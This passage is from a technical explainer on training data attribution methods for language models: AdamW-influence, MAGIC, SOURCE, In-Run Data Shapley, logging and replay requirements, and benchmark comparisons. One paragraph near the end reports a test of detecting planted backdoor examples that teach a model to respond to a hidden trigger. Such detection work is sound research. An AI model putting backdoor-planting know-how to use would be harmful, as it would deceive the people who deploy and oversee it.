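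Leaving aside some small corrections, it then moves the parameter by −η·m/√v and pulls it slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay.

AdamW changes both the size and the timing of an example's effect compared with SGD. Suppose one parameter usually has gradients of about 0.01 and another has gradients of about 1. AdamW moves both by similar amounts, but under the SGD formula the second would move 100 times as far. If β₁ is 0.9, only 10 percent of a gradient's direct effect occurs at its own step, and the rest occurs at later steps through the momentum average m.

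Deng and colleagues correct this with a method called AdamW-influence. Instead of following only the shift in the parameters, Δθ, they also follow the shifts in the two averages, Δm and Δv. Leaving out an example changes the batch gradient at that step by some amount Δg. At later steps, the gradient changes because the parameters have shifted, so Δg is HₜΔθ. At every step, the three shifts follow

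- Δm ← β₁Δm + (1 − β₁)Δg
- Δv ← β₂Δv + 2(1 − β₂)g·Δg
- Δθ ← (1 − ηλ)Δθ − η(Δm/√v − m·Δv/(2v^1.5)),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and the same small corrections are left out.

These updates are linear in the three shifts, so a single larger matrix can replace I − ηH at each step. The backward recurrence still works, but its summary matrix is three times as wide, which triples the memory and computation for that part of the method. The final embeddings are no larger.

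To test the correction, Deng and colleagues removed randomly chosen training examples one at a time, 200 from runs on MNIST and 50 from runs with language models. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instructions. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
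| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

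The correction helped in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with SGD instead, the SGD formula scored higher than AdamW-influence. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.001, the scores were 0.707 and 0.047 respectively. The gain therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimiser that trained the model.

### Why long runs remain difficult

Correlations fell as learning rates rose, even with the right optimiser. Larger steps move the model further from the point where the linear approximation holds, and more steps give the errors longer to accumulate. On MNIST, Deng and colleagues found that this approximation caused nearly all the remaining error after the correction. For examples used very close to the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in each batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

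Their additional GPT-2 results show how quickly accuracy can fall. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and sequences of 256 tokens, doubling the number of training sequences from 512 to 1,024 lengthened the run from only 48 steps to 96 and lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the correlation barely changed, from 0.810 to 0.785.

Apertus trained for 2.6 million steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00011. These experiments don't show that the formula would give accurate scores for examples from early in such a run. Liu and colleagues have since tested AdamW-influence on larger models, but their runs had only 16 steps.

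Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error in each example's predicted effect. Researchers could at least use it to identify unreliable scores. It requires one extra curvature calculation per step but no retraining. On MNIST, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

### What the log must contain

A store of sketches alone isn't enough to trace effects through training. The developer also needs:

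- the examples in each batch and the order of the batches
- the learning rate at every step
- AdamW's two averages at every step, for the coordinates in the sketch
- the optimiser's fixed settings, such as β₁, β₂ and the weight decay, and the divisor used for any gradient clipping.

The identifiers and the two averages take little space compared with the sketches. Eight-byte identifiers for the 3.7 billion sequences in our hypothetical run would fill 30 GB. If each sketch kept 16,384 coordinates, the two averages would take 131 KB per step in 32-bit precision, or about 340 GB over 2.6 million steps. The sketches would take more than 100 TB in half precision.

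Ordinary checkpoints can't replace these records. A checkpoint includes AdamW's averages for one step, but with β₂ = 0.95, a gradient loses most of its weight even in the average of the squares within a few dozen steps. If the log covers every example in every batch, the developer could sum the gradients and recompute the averages from the start of training. A log of only 1 percent of the examples wouldn't allow that, and it would provide only a rough estimate of the curvature that the recurrence uses at each step.

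The developer must also choose the kind of sketch before training, because AdamW's rescaling can't be applied later to a random projection. Deng and colleagues instead keep a fixed random subset of the gradient's entries and, for language models, average the scores from ten such subsets. Keeping only a subset may lose some accuracy when sketches are short, as it did in Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 tests.

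### Scoring examples during training

In-Run Data Shapley avoids storing gradients by scoring each example as training uses it. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. A member's share is the average amount it adds across all the groups it could join.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* applies this rule to one step at a time. The gain is the drop in a query's loss, and the possible groups are subsets of the batch. With a first-order approximation, each example adds the same amount to every group, so the method doesn't have to try them all. An example's share is the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the query's, which is its TracIn score for that step. A second-order version subtracts credit when several examples in the batch push the model in the same direction, so near-copies share the credit.

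The method adds the query to the training batch, so a single backward pass supplies the activations and output gradients for both. It computes the inner products from those vectors without building full gradients. In tests on GPT-2, the error in the estimated change in loss at each step was generally less than 10 percent for the first-order version and less than 4 percent for the second-order version.

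These scores can help with choosing training data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* describes training GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile and scoring each piece of text by its contribution to performance on held-out text. About 16 percent of the pieces had negative second-order scores. A new model trained without those pieces needed about 25 percent fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

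But the queries have to be chosen before training starts, so they can't cover unexpected behaviors such as GPT-5.1's goblins. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* suggests using saved checkpoints to approximate the scores for queries that arrive later. Like TracIn, the method also credits an example for its effect at the step where it was used, without following that effect through later steps.

An example's influence also depends on the optimiser. Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values by repeatedly retraining a model on subsets of its data, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058, so an example that is influential under one optimiser may not be under the other.

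They then developed a version of In-Run Data Shapley for Adam. Within one training run, its scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.843 for scores that assumed SGD. This result covers only an example's immediate effect. The GPT-2 results from Deng and colleagues show that the effect remaining after even 96 steps is much harder to predict.

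## What can be recomputed after training, and what is lost if it was not saved?

A developer who logs sketches has to choose a compression method before training starts, and a better one may appear while the sketches are still in use. Someone who saved LoGra sketches in 2024 would now have records that are larger and less accurate than the one-bit sketches Heo and colleagues introduced in 2026. A developer who kept the checkpoints and the training data could switch methods by recomputing each example's gradients at the saved checkpoints. Influence functions also need gradients at the final model, but logging during training captures gradients only from earlier versions of it.

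This argument is hard to rebut for fine-tuning, where recomputing gradients for a few million examples takes only days on one or two GPUs. For pretraining, a post-hoc pass repeats the forward and backward passes and skips little except the optimiser's update, so it takes about as much compute as training on the data once. Inline logging seems to add a small fraction of that. The developer can save the new sketches, so each checkpoint needs only one pass. Running the pass on a 1 percent sample takes 1 percent of the compute, but it misses rare causes as easily as a 1 percent log does.

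A post-hoc pass also can't supply the gradients that data value embedding and AdamW-influence use, because most of them were computed on model weights that existed for only one step. To recover them, the developer has to load the preceding checkpoint and replay training from there. An exact replay of the whole run with logging switched on would produce the same sketches as logging during the original run, so no information would be lost, but the extra compute would rise from a few percent of the training budget to all of it.

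### What each item needs

| Item | Can a developer recover it? | From what? | At what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the final model | Yes | Final weights and training data | About one pass of training |
| Gradients at a saved checkpoint | Yes | That checkpoint and the data | Another pass for each checkpoint |
| Gradients between checkpoints | Only by replay | The preceding full checkpoint and the items in the next four rows | Training from that checkpoint to the step, or the whole run for all steps |
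| Batch order | Only if the data loader is deterministic | Its seed, code and list of files | Almost nothing |
| Learning rates | Usually | The schedule, plus a record of any manual changes | Almost nothing |
| Optimiser moments (AdamW's two averages) | Yes | A full checkpoint, or replay from an earlier one | Nothing extra at a full checkpoint; otherwise the replay |
| Random seeds | No, though a short replay can test a guess | The trained weights don't reveal them | A few bytes to save in advance |
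| Reinforcement-learning rollouts (the model's own responses) | Rarely | The exact model from each round, the prompts, the sampling seeds and the same software | Generating every response again |
| Rewards | Sometimes | The saved responses and the same version of the scorer | Scoring every response again; human ratings are gone |

A training configuration describes the planned run, but engineers sometimes skip a bad batch, lower the learning rate by hand or go back to an earlier checkpoint after the loss jumps. If nobody logged these changes, a replay from the configuration won't reproduce the original run.

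Many projects publish only the weights from each checkpoint, which leaves out AdamW's moving averages. Someone with the batch order could approximate them by computing gradients for the last hundred or so batches at the saved weights, since older gradients contribute little to the averages when β₂ is 0.95. This is an inference and still needs testing. *Bergson* notes that when only a model's final checkpoint is public, as with Llama and Qwen, outsiders can use methods based on intermediate checkpoints only for their own fine-tuning.

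*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact restart of a training run that a platform time limit had stopped at step 88,788 of 91,553. The team resumed the run from the stored parameters, optimiser state, position in the data and random-number state. The remaining 3 percent took 0.7 hours of training, after 2.35 hours of preparation, mostly to rebuild the tokenised dataset. Saving the processed data as well as the raw text can therefore make a short replay much faster.

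### Why a replay may not match

Even with every item in the table, a replay can produce slightly different parameters, because computers round the result of every addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on timing, the software version, the chip and how many GPUs share the work. Software can force a fixed order on one setup, though this usually slows training, and it can't easily reproduce the order used by a different kind of chip several years earlier.

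Deng and colleagues call this system-level error and note that it affects retraining as much as attribution. It was small compared with the other errors in their experiments, but their runs were short, and small differences can grow. In one of the models that Lee and colleagues trained, the derivative of the query's loss grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent for each step they traced it back. If rounding differences grew at the same rate, a difference of one part in ten million would be about 90 times larger after 1,000 steps and billions of times larger after 5,000.

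Rounding matters more for some analyses than for others. Recomputing gradients at a saved checkpoint involves no accumulated drift, so rounding changes only their last digits. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out needs much more precision. In one test by Lee and colleagues, removing 1 percent of the data typically changed the loss by only about 0.000006, measured to a precision of about 0.000001.

A developer who can't replay a run exactly can limit the drift by starting each replayed segment from its own saved checkpoint, so that errors don't carry over from earlier segments. The developer can then compare the end of each segment with the next saved checkpoint. If the two differ widely, the gradients recomputed for that segment come from a similar model rather than the one originally trained.

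### SOURCE: a few checkpoints instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method for following effects through training without replaying it. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature, gradients and learning rate as constant within each one. This reduces the long product of matrices in the unrolled influence formula to two simple factors.

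Take one direction with curvature σ, and a segment of K steps with an average learning rate of η. An effect that already exists when the segment begins shrinks by a factor of

exp(−ηKσ).

Training on an example during the segment adds an effect proportional to its gradient times

(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

SOURCE computes the effect each segment adds, shrinks it by the factors for all later segments, and sums the results. The score is the inner product of this sum with the query gradient.

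Suppose a segment has 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. In a steep direction with a curvature of 1, the second factor is almost 1, which matches the inverse curvature an influence function would use. In a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 9.5, whereas the inverse curvature is 100. The inverse curvature is accurate only if training has had time to settle in that direction, and 100 steps aren't enough in the flat one. After another such segment, about 90 percent of the effect in the flat direction remains, but almost none of the effect in the steep direction does.

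With one segment, SOURCE gives nearly the same scores as an influence function with a damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here. Developers can therefore calculate the damping from the training schedule instead of tuning it.

EK-FAC provides the curvature along each direction. Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints in three segments, which takes six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions at one checkpoint. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, so its computation grows with the number of segments rather than the number of checkpoints. SOURCE needs the length and average learning rate of each segment. It doesn't need the order of the batches because it averages over all the places in a segment where an example could have appeared.

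SOURCE is most useful when training has several stages. If a model learns from one dataset and then another, the influence function treats the final parameters as optimal for both, even if the model forgot much of the first dataset during the second stage. Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers in two stages and predicted how removing first-stage data would affect the finished models. They also tested models whose training was stopped early. In these settings, SOURCE applied to one trained model usually had a higher LDS than other methods whose scores were averaged over ten models.

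The evidence comes from small models, the largest being a GPT-2 with about 120 million parameters. All the methods were also much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example than of removing a large group. A developer can use SOURCE to identify which pretraining data mattered after fine-tuning, but its assumptions are weakest when the model is changing quickly. Adding segments in those periods should help, but requires more passes over the data.

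### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC avoids these approximations by treating all of training as one long calculation. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes how the query's loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The calculation starts with the query gradient at the end of training and then works back through the run. At each step, it needs to:

1. Load the parameters, the optimiser's averages and the batch from that step.
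2. Compute how the weight of each example in the batch affects the query's loss through that step's update.
3. Carry the derivative of the query's loss back to the state before the step.

Because the saved state includes AdamW's averages, MAGIC accounts for the optimiser without a separate correction. The derivative is exact apart from rounding. The remaining approximation is the linear extrapolation from a slight change in an example's weight to its complete removal.

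MAGIC needs the training states in reverse order, but storing them all would take far too much space. A developer usually can't recover them by running the updates backwards. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that even plain SGD is not reversible, and that reversible training methods have problems with numerical precision. The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, instead saves a few states and replays training to rebuild the others. It splits the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then splits the last segment in the same way. It repeats this until it has a few consecutive states, uses and deletes them, and moves on to the segment before.

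*Bergson* includes this algorithm and a variant that uses more disk space and less computation. For a run of N steps, the variant's computation grows in proportion to N and its disk use in proportion to √N. One way to do this is to save a state every √N steps and rebuild one segment at a time. The table compares the approaches for a run of 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors and the backward calculation that all of them need.

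| Approach | States kept | Times the run's steps are computed |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 10,000 | 1 |
| REPLAY, two segments per split | About 27 | About 14 |
| REPLAY, ten segments per split | About 40 | About 5 |
| Variant with √N storage | About 100 on disk and 100 in memory | About 2 |

*MAGIC* reports that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one query on a small CIFAR-10 model, it took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But MAGIC needs another backward run for every new query, while TRAK and EK-FAC can answer many queries with roughly the same total compute as one. If pretraining cost $1 million, each MAGIC query would cost $3 million to $5 million.

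When *MAGIC* tested the removal of random 1 percent subsets from CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA, its LDS was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change in loss, which TRAK and EK-FAC got wrong by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy fell as the removed subsets grew to 20 percent of the data, because its linear approximation no longer fit.

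These tests keep the starting parameters and data order fixed, so retraining adds no random variation. This suits MAGIC, which predicts one particular run, better than methods designed to predict an average over runs. *Bergson* used a similar test with GPT-2 and found an LDS of 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for EK-FAC.

MAGIC also works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives infinite derivatives, and had to alter the training procedure to get useful ones. A common change is to adjust the damping term inside AdamW's square root, which stops the optimiser from dividing by numbers close to zero. A developer can't make such changes to a run that has already finished. Another workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps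 as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps gets no scores.

### What happened over a full training run

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions and short pieces of code. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. The 152-million-parameter model learned to solve all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

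The first attempt used MAGIC to score all 30,518 steps of an 86-million-parameter run. As MAGIC worked backwards, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Even 0.4 percent compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the whole run, and a 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. The score was infinite or undefined for 44.7 percent of the training blocks (passages of 512 tokens).

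This kind of growth can occur wherever the loss curves downward. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.045, a small shift in a parameter grows by 0.45 percent at each step. Under the linear formula, that growth continues forever, but a real shift soon reaches a region where the loss has a different shape.

Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward calculation, which left the trained model unchanged. Every score was now finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one random seed and 0.168 for another. Each test used only 12 retrained subsets, so these results could have come from chance or from moderately useful scores, but not from scores nearly as accurate as those in MAGIC's earlier tests. More damping inside AdamW didn't help either. None of the settings they tried produced a model that both learned arithmetic and had stable scores over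 the full run.

Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints from the 152-million-parameter run and trained each for 100 more steps on blocks the model had not seen. They scored only those 100 steps. To test the scores, they drew 48 random subsets, each with 1 percent of the blocks, and repeated the window without each subset. The LDS figures below are medians over eight queries.

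| Stage at the start of the window | Problems solved | Median LDS | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

Plain inner products between gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS of only 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of this model, so following the 100 steps made a large difference.

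For the smaller model, the LDS fell quickly as the windows got longer. With 256 blocks per batch, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. It was also only 0.08 with 64 blocks per batch, but those windows differed in length as well, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of window length. The 400-step limit isn't universal. *Bergson* describes using MAGIC to score roughly 1,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the top-scoring tokens raised the loss far more than removing random ones, although this is an easier test than predicting the effects of many random removals.

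The rankings of individual blocks also applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks with a different batch size, optimiser or damping, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed just as poorly. The scores can still be right for their own run, but such a ranking is a poor basis for deciding which individual documents to drop from the next model's training data.

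Patterns across the four formats were more stable. While the skill was developing, worked examples and single facts appeared two to three times as often as expected among both the most helpful 5 percent of blocks and the most harmful 5 percent. Lee and colleagues then continued training from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, leaving out one format at a time. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. Without single facts, it solved 126. Removing the code or the verbal descriptions had little clear effect. The worked examples used the same layout as the test, so they may have mattered partly because they taught the model how to write its answers.

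### How far apart should checkpoints be?

With a full checkpoint every 5,000 steps, a developer can reach any 100-step window by replaying at most 5,000 steps. For a run like Apertus, with 2.6 million steps and 96 GB per full checkpoint, that is at most 0.2 percent of the run, and the checkpoints take about 50 TB. Saving one every 100 steps would take about 2.5 petabytes. Each checkpoint must include the optimiser's averages and the random-number state, and the developer must also keep the batch order.

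If exact replay isn't possible, saving checkpoints more often limits how far the replayed parameters can drift from the original run. The right interval depends on how quickly they drift, which a developer can measure by replaying one interval and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. Extra checkpoints are also worthwhile when the training stage or data mix changes, because SOURCE needs segments in which the model's gradients stay roughly constant.

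Saving checkpoints closer together can't extend the range of the scores. Scores from a window measure how examples affected the model at the end of those 100 steps, and linking thousands of windows together would repeat the full-run calculation that failed. The original training steps also might not give scores as good as those in the test windows. Lee and colleagues used batches of 512 blocks for the windows in the table, but the original run used batches of 64, a size that did badly in the smaller model. They also trained the windows on unseen data instead of replaying old steps. Repeating the test on replayed steps, with the original batch size and learning rate, would show whether the scores are as good.

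### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, removing one response would change later training data as well as the parameters, a problem that no choice of checkpoints can solve. The model writes responses, a scorer gives them rewards, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. If a reward for a goblin metaphor makes mentions of goblins slightly more common in the next round, some of the mentions that training rewards later are effects of that first response.

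In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by analysing one round at a time. They study PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and training on it. The data are fixed within each round, so they can use TracIn to score each record's effect on a chosen action or on the expected reward. Each record contains the situation, the action, the reward, the probability of the action and two estimates of how good the outcome was. For a language model, the record is a prompt and the model's complete response.

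The scores help improve training. In several games and control tasks, dropping harmful records let the model match the results of standard training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. When Hu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, this filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter. But they acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A response can score near zero in its own round and still matter a lot by changing the responses the model writes later.

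In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) separates two questions that have the same answer for a fixed dataset. The first is how the final model would differ if training skipped an example but used the same later data. The second is how it would differ if the changed model collected new data. The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the model tries a poor answer, gets a low reward and switches to a better answer in the next round. With the later data held fixed, removing the poor answer from training may appear to help. But without that failure, the model might not have tried the better answer.

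Rege proves that, in general, even perfect replays can't determine the effect on a model that collects new data. This holds even for someone who knows the original probability of every possible future and how the model would learn from each. Two environments can match in all these respects and still respond differently to a changed model.

However, saved data are enough if three conditions hold: the model affects what happens next only through its actions, the developer knows the probability of each action, and the original model could have produced everything the changed model might. The developer can then give more weight to the saved sequences that the changed model would have been more likely than the original to produce. Some language-model training comes close to meeting these conditions, with a fixed list of prompts and a reward model that doesn't change. It no longer does if the system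 picks new prompts based on the model's progress and nobody records the rule for picking them.

However, these weights would be very noisy for long responses. If the changed model made every token in a 1,000-token response 1 percent more likely, that response would get about 21,000 times its original weight. Small updates reduce the problem. In a simple two-choice setting, Rege shows that the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to about a quarter. But the proof assumes that no choice has a probability close to 0 or 1, and language models often give tokens such probabilities.

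## How well do scores from compressed gradients predict retraining?

*Bergson* provides the clearest side-by-side test, scoring four attribution methods against the same 400 retrained models. The models are copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on random subsets of WikiText, and the queries are 50 items from the test set.

| Method | Gradients it uses | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Full, at every training step | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 |
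| SOURCE | Full, at a few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | Full, at the final checkpoint | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 1,024 numbers per layer, at the final checkpoint | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from differences other than compression, since EK-FAC's LDS is 0.73 lower than MAGIC's even though both use full gradients. TrackStar, which compresses gradients, scores another 0.07 lower. That drop is more than a quarter of EK-FAC's score, but compression may not cause all of it, because TrackStar also computes the curvature differently and scales every gradient to length 1.

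Using one checkpoint accounts for only part of the drop of 0.73, since SOURCE uses several and recovers only 0.13 of it. The rest comes partly from errors in the curvature approximation and partly from a mismatch between what the methods estimate and what the test measures. MAGIC's near-perfect score implies that the models were retrained with the data in a fixed order, whereas Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE to estimate an average over many possible orders. Even a perfect estimate of that average could score well below 1 on this test.

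### The same methods with and without compression

Liu and colleagues measure more cleanly how much compression reduces accuracy, because they ran two methods with both full and compressed gradients on the same training runs. They compared the scores with trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which removes each of 50 sequences in turn from a 16-step run. The table shows the average rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes in loss, with the time to score 64 queries on one B200 GPU in brackets. A dash means the method exceeded the test's memory or disk limit.

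| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, 64 × 64 projection | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
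| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

For EK-FAC, compression made little difference on the two smaller models. The compressed version scored 0.035 higher on GPT-2, but this is weak evidence of a real advantage because every query uses the same 50 removed sequences and each model has only one random seed. On OLMo-3-7B, compression reduced the correlation by a quarter and made scoring 27 times faster.

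Shortening AdamW-influence's sketches from 8,192 entries per layer to 512 lowered the correlation between its scores and retraining results by 0.08 on GPT-2 and by 0.20 on OLMo. The uncompressed version ran out of GPU memory on the larger models, so nobody knows how much correlation even the 8,192-entry sketches lose there.

These sketches are also much larger than a pretraining run could store. Liu and colleagues average the scores from ten separate sets of entries, so "8,192 entries" means 81,920 numbers per layer. In their speed tests, they tracked 196 linear layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With that many layers, each sequence would take about 32 MB in half precision, 2,000 times the size of a 16 KB sketch.

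The short runs make retraining results easier to predict. Each run covered only 65,536 tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, so later steps had little chance to weaken or redirect an example's effect. In Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, lengthening a run from 48 steps to 96 at a higher learning rate halved the accuracy of AdamW-influence. The correlations in the table would therefore probably be much lower for a full training run.

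MAGIC scored lower in Liu and colleagues' test than in *Bergson*'s, probably because of the optimiser's settings. Liu and colleagues trained with ordinary AdamW settings, while *Bergson*'s test used extra damping inside Adam's square root, which helps keep training smooth.

### When there is little signal to find

The sketches in *Traceprop* are far smaller, with 8 × 8 numbers per layer. On a small transformer trained from scratch with LoRA, they reached an LDS of 0.641, against 0.639 for LogIX's best configuration with the same storage. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.004 to 0.008, so any real gap is tiny. Traceprop's sketches scored 0.586 without curvature, which means curvature helped much less than it did for LoGra on GPT-2.

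This comparison shows that small sketches can work, but it doesn't test gradients captured during training, because all the scores came from the finished model. *Traceprop* tests those by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With TRAK-style scoring, gradients summed over the training steps had an LDS of 0.174 (standard deviation 0.066), and gradients from the final checkpoint had 0.097 (standard deviation 0.051). Logging during training didn't visibly lower the score, but with standard deviations this large and only one training run, the result is too uncertain to show that it helps.

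On Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the same task, the experiment couldn't have separated a good method from a useless one. The best possible LDS was estimated at 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.321. Traceprop got 0.070, LogIX 0.065 and random scores −0.014. *Traceprop* suggests that a pretrained model already has most of the features the task needs and barely depends on any single fine-tuning example. When training changed only a linear classifier on top of a frozen GPT-2, the LDS rose to 0.47. That setting is close to the simple models for which statisticians first derived influence functions.

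*Traceprop* also tries to find mislabelled training examples by their self-influence, the inner product of an example's gradient with itself. This is the square of the gradient norm, so ranking by either gives the same order. Both rank a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one 79.5 percent of the time. Adding TRAK's curvature lowered this to 78.1 percent, while ranking by loss alone gave 70.5 percent and random ranking 48.6 percent. A developer who only wants to find bad labels could record each example's gradient norm instead of storing its compressed gradient.

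*Traceprop* also tests how well different methods find planted backdoor examples, which teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger. They were easier to find by comparing the model's internal representations than by using any gradient method. An obvious trigger gives the planted examples similar representations, so the test favours that comparison. The run also failed one of its validity checks, and *Traceprop* omits the exact figures, so the result deserves little weight.

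### Why scores from different papers don't compare

EK-FAC's score for GPT-2 on WikiText text is 0.257 in *Bergson*'s test, 0.394 in Li and colleagues' test of LoRIF and 0.681 in Liu and colleagues' test. The last of these even used Bergson's code. The method is essentially the same each time, but the experiments measure different things:

- **What the tester removes.** Li and colleagues retrained on random halves of the data. Liu and colleagues removed one sequence from one step.
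- **Whether the runs vary.** A fixed batch order removes the penalty from random variation for methods that follow one run, but not for methods that estimate an average.
- **How training went.** A 16-step run leaves the model close to where it started, so gradients at its final checkpoint still resemble those from training. Bergson's documentation notes that influence functions seem to benefit from smooth training and, in some toy models, depend on the damping.

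The number of queries can also affect accuracy. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) introduces SPELL, which scores many queries from a limited number of replays of training. The paper tests SPELL by fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter GPT-2-style model on 2,048 short stories and removing a random 1 or 5 percent of them. With the number of replays fixed at 50, SPELL's accuracy falls as the number of queries grows. An LDS for SPELL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many queries and replays were used.

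Changing the model can even reverse the ranking of two methods. SOURCE beat EK-FAC on GPT-2 in both *Bergson*'s test and Liu and colleagues' test, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B it scored 0.275 and EK-FAC scored 0.432. *Bergson* did obtain scores similar to those in *MAGIC* when it matched most of that paper's settings. A developer choosing between methods should therefore compare scores from the same experiment, preferably one that resembles their own training run.

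### What stands in for retraining at large scale

For large models, researchers replace retraining with easier tests, and each covers only part of the question.

The main test for EOGP on models of up to 32 billion parameters is how closely its scores agree with EK-FAC's. This agreement measures only what compression loses. If EK-FAC's LDS were 0.26, a sketch that reproduced its scores perfectly would also have an LDS of 0.26. EOGP's results therefore show that a small sketch can preserve EK-FAC's ranking, but they don't show that this ranking accurately predicts the effects of retraining.

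Removing the top-ranked data and retraining is a causal test that needs only a few runs. When *Bergson* removed the 10 percent of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest for a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss on the queries rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent. But the test doesn't evaluate the order within the top 10 percent or the scores of the remaining 90 percent, and the tail-patch score has a similar limit.

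*Bergson* also includes a set of synthetic facts and measures how often a method retrieves training text that logically implies the answer to a query. This test has a known correct answer and requires no retraining, but the text that implies an answer isn't always the text the model learned it from. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, keyword search was better at finding text that implied the answer, but training on TrackStar's results improved the model more.

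### Do the effects of separate examples add up?

Every LDS test predicts the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their scores. *Bergson* states this additivity as an assumption behind all of its methods. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows where the assumption fails.

Suppose a model has only one parameter, that removing either of two near-identical documents would shift it by 0.1, and that a shift of x raises the query's loss by x + x². Removing one document raises the loss by 0.11. Removing both shifts the parameter by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.24, more than twice as much. The usual influence score keeps only the linear term, x, so it predicts increases of 0.1 for each document and 0.2 for the pair.

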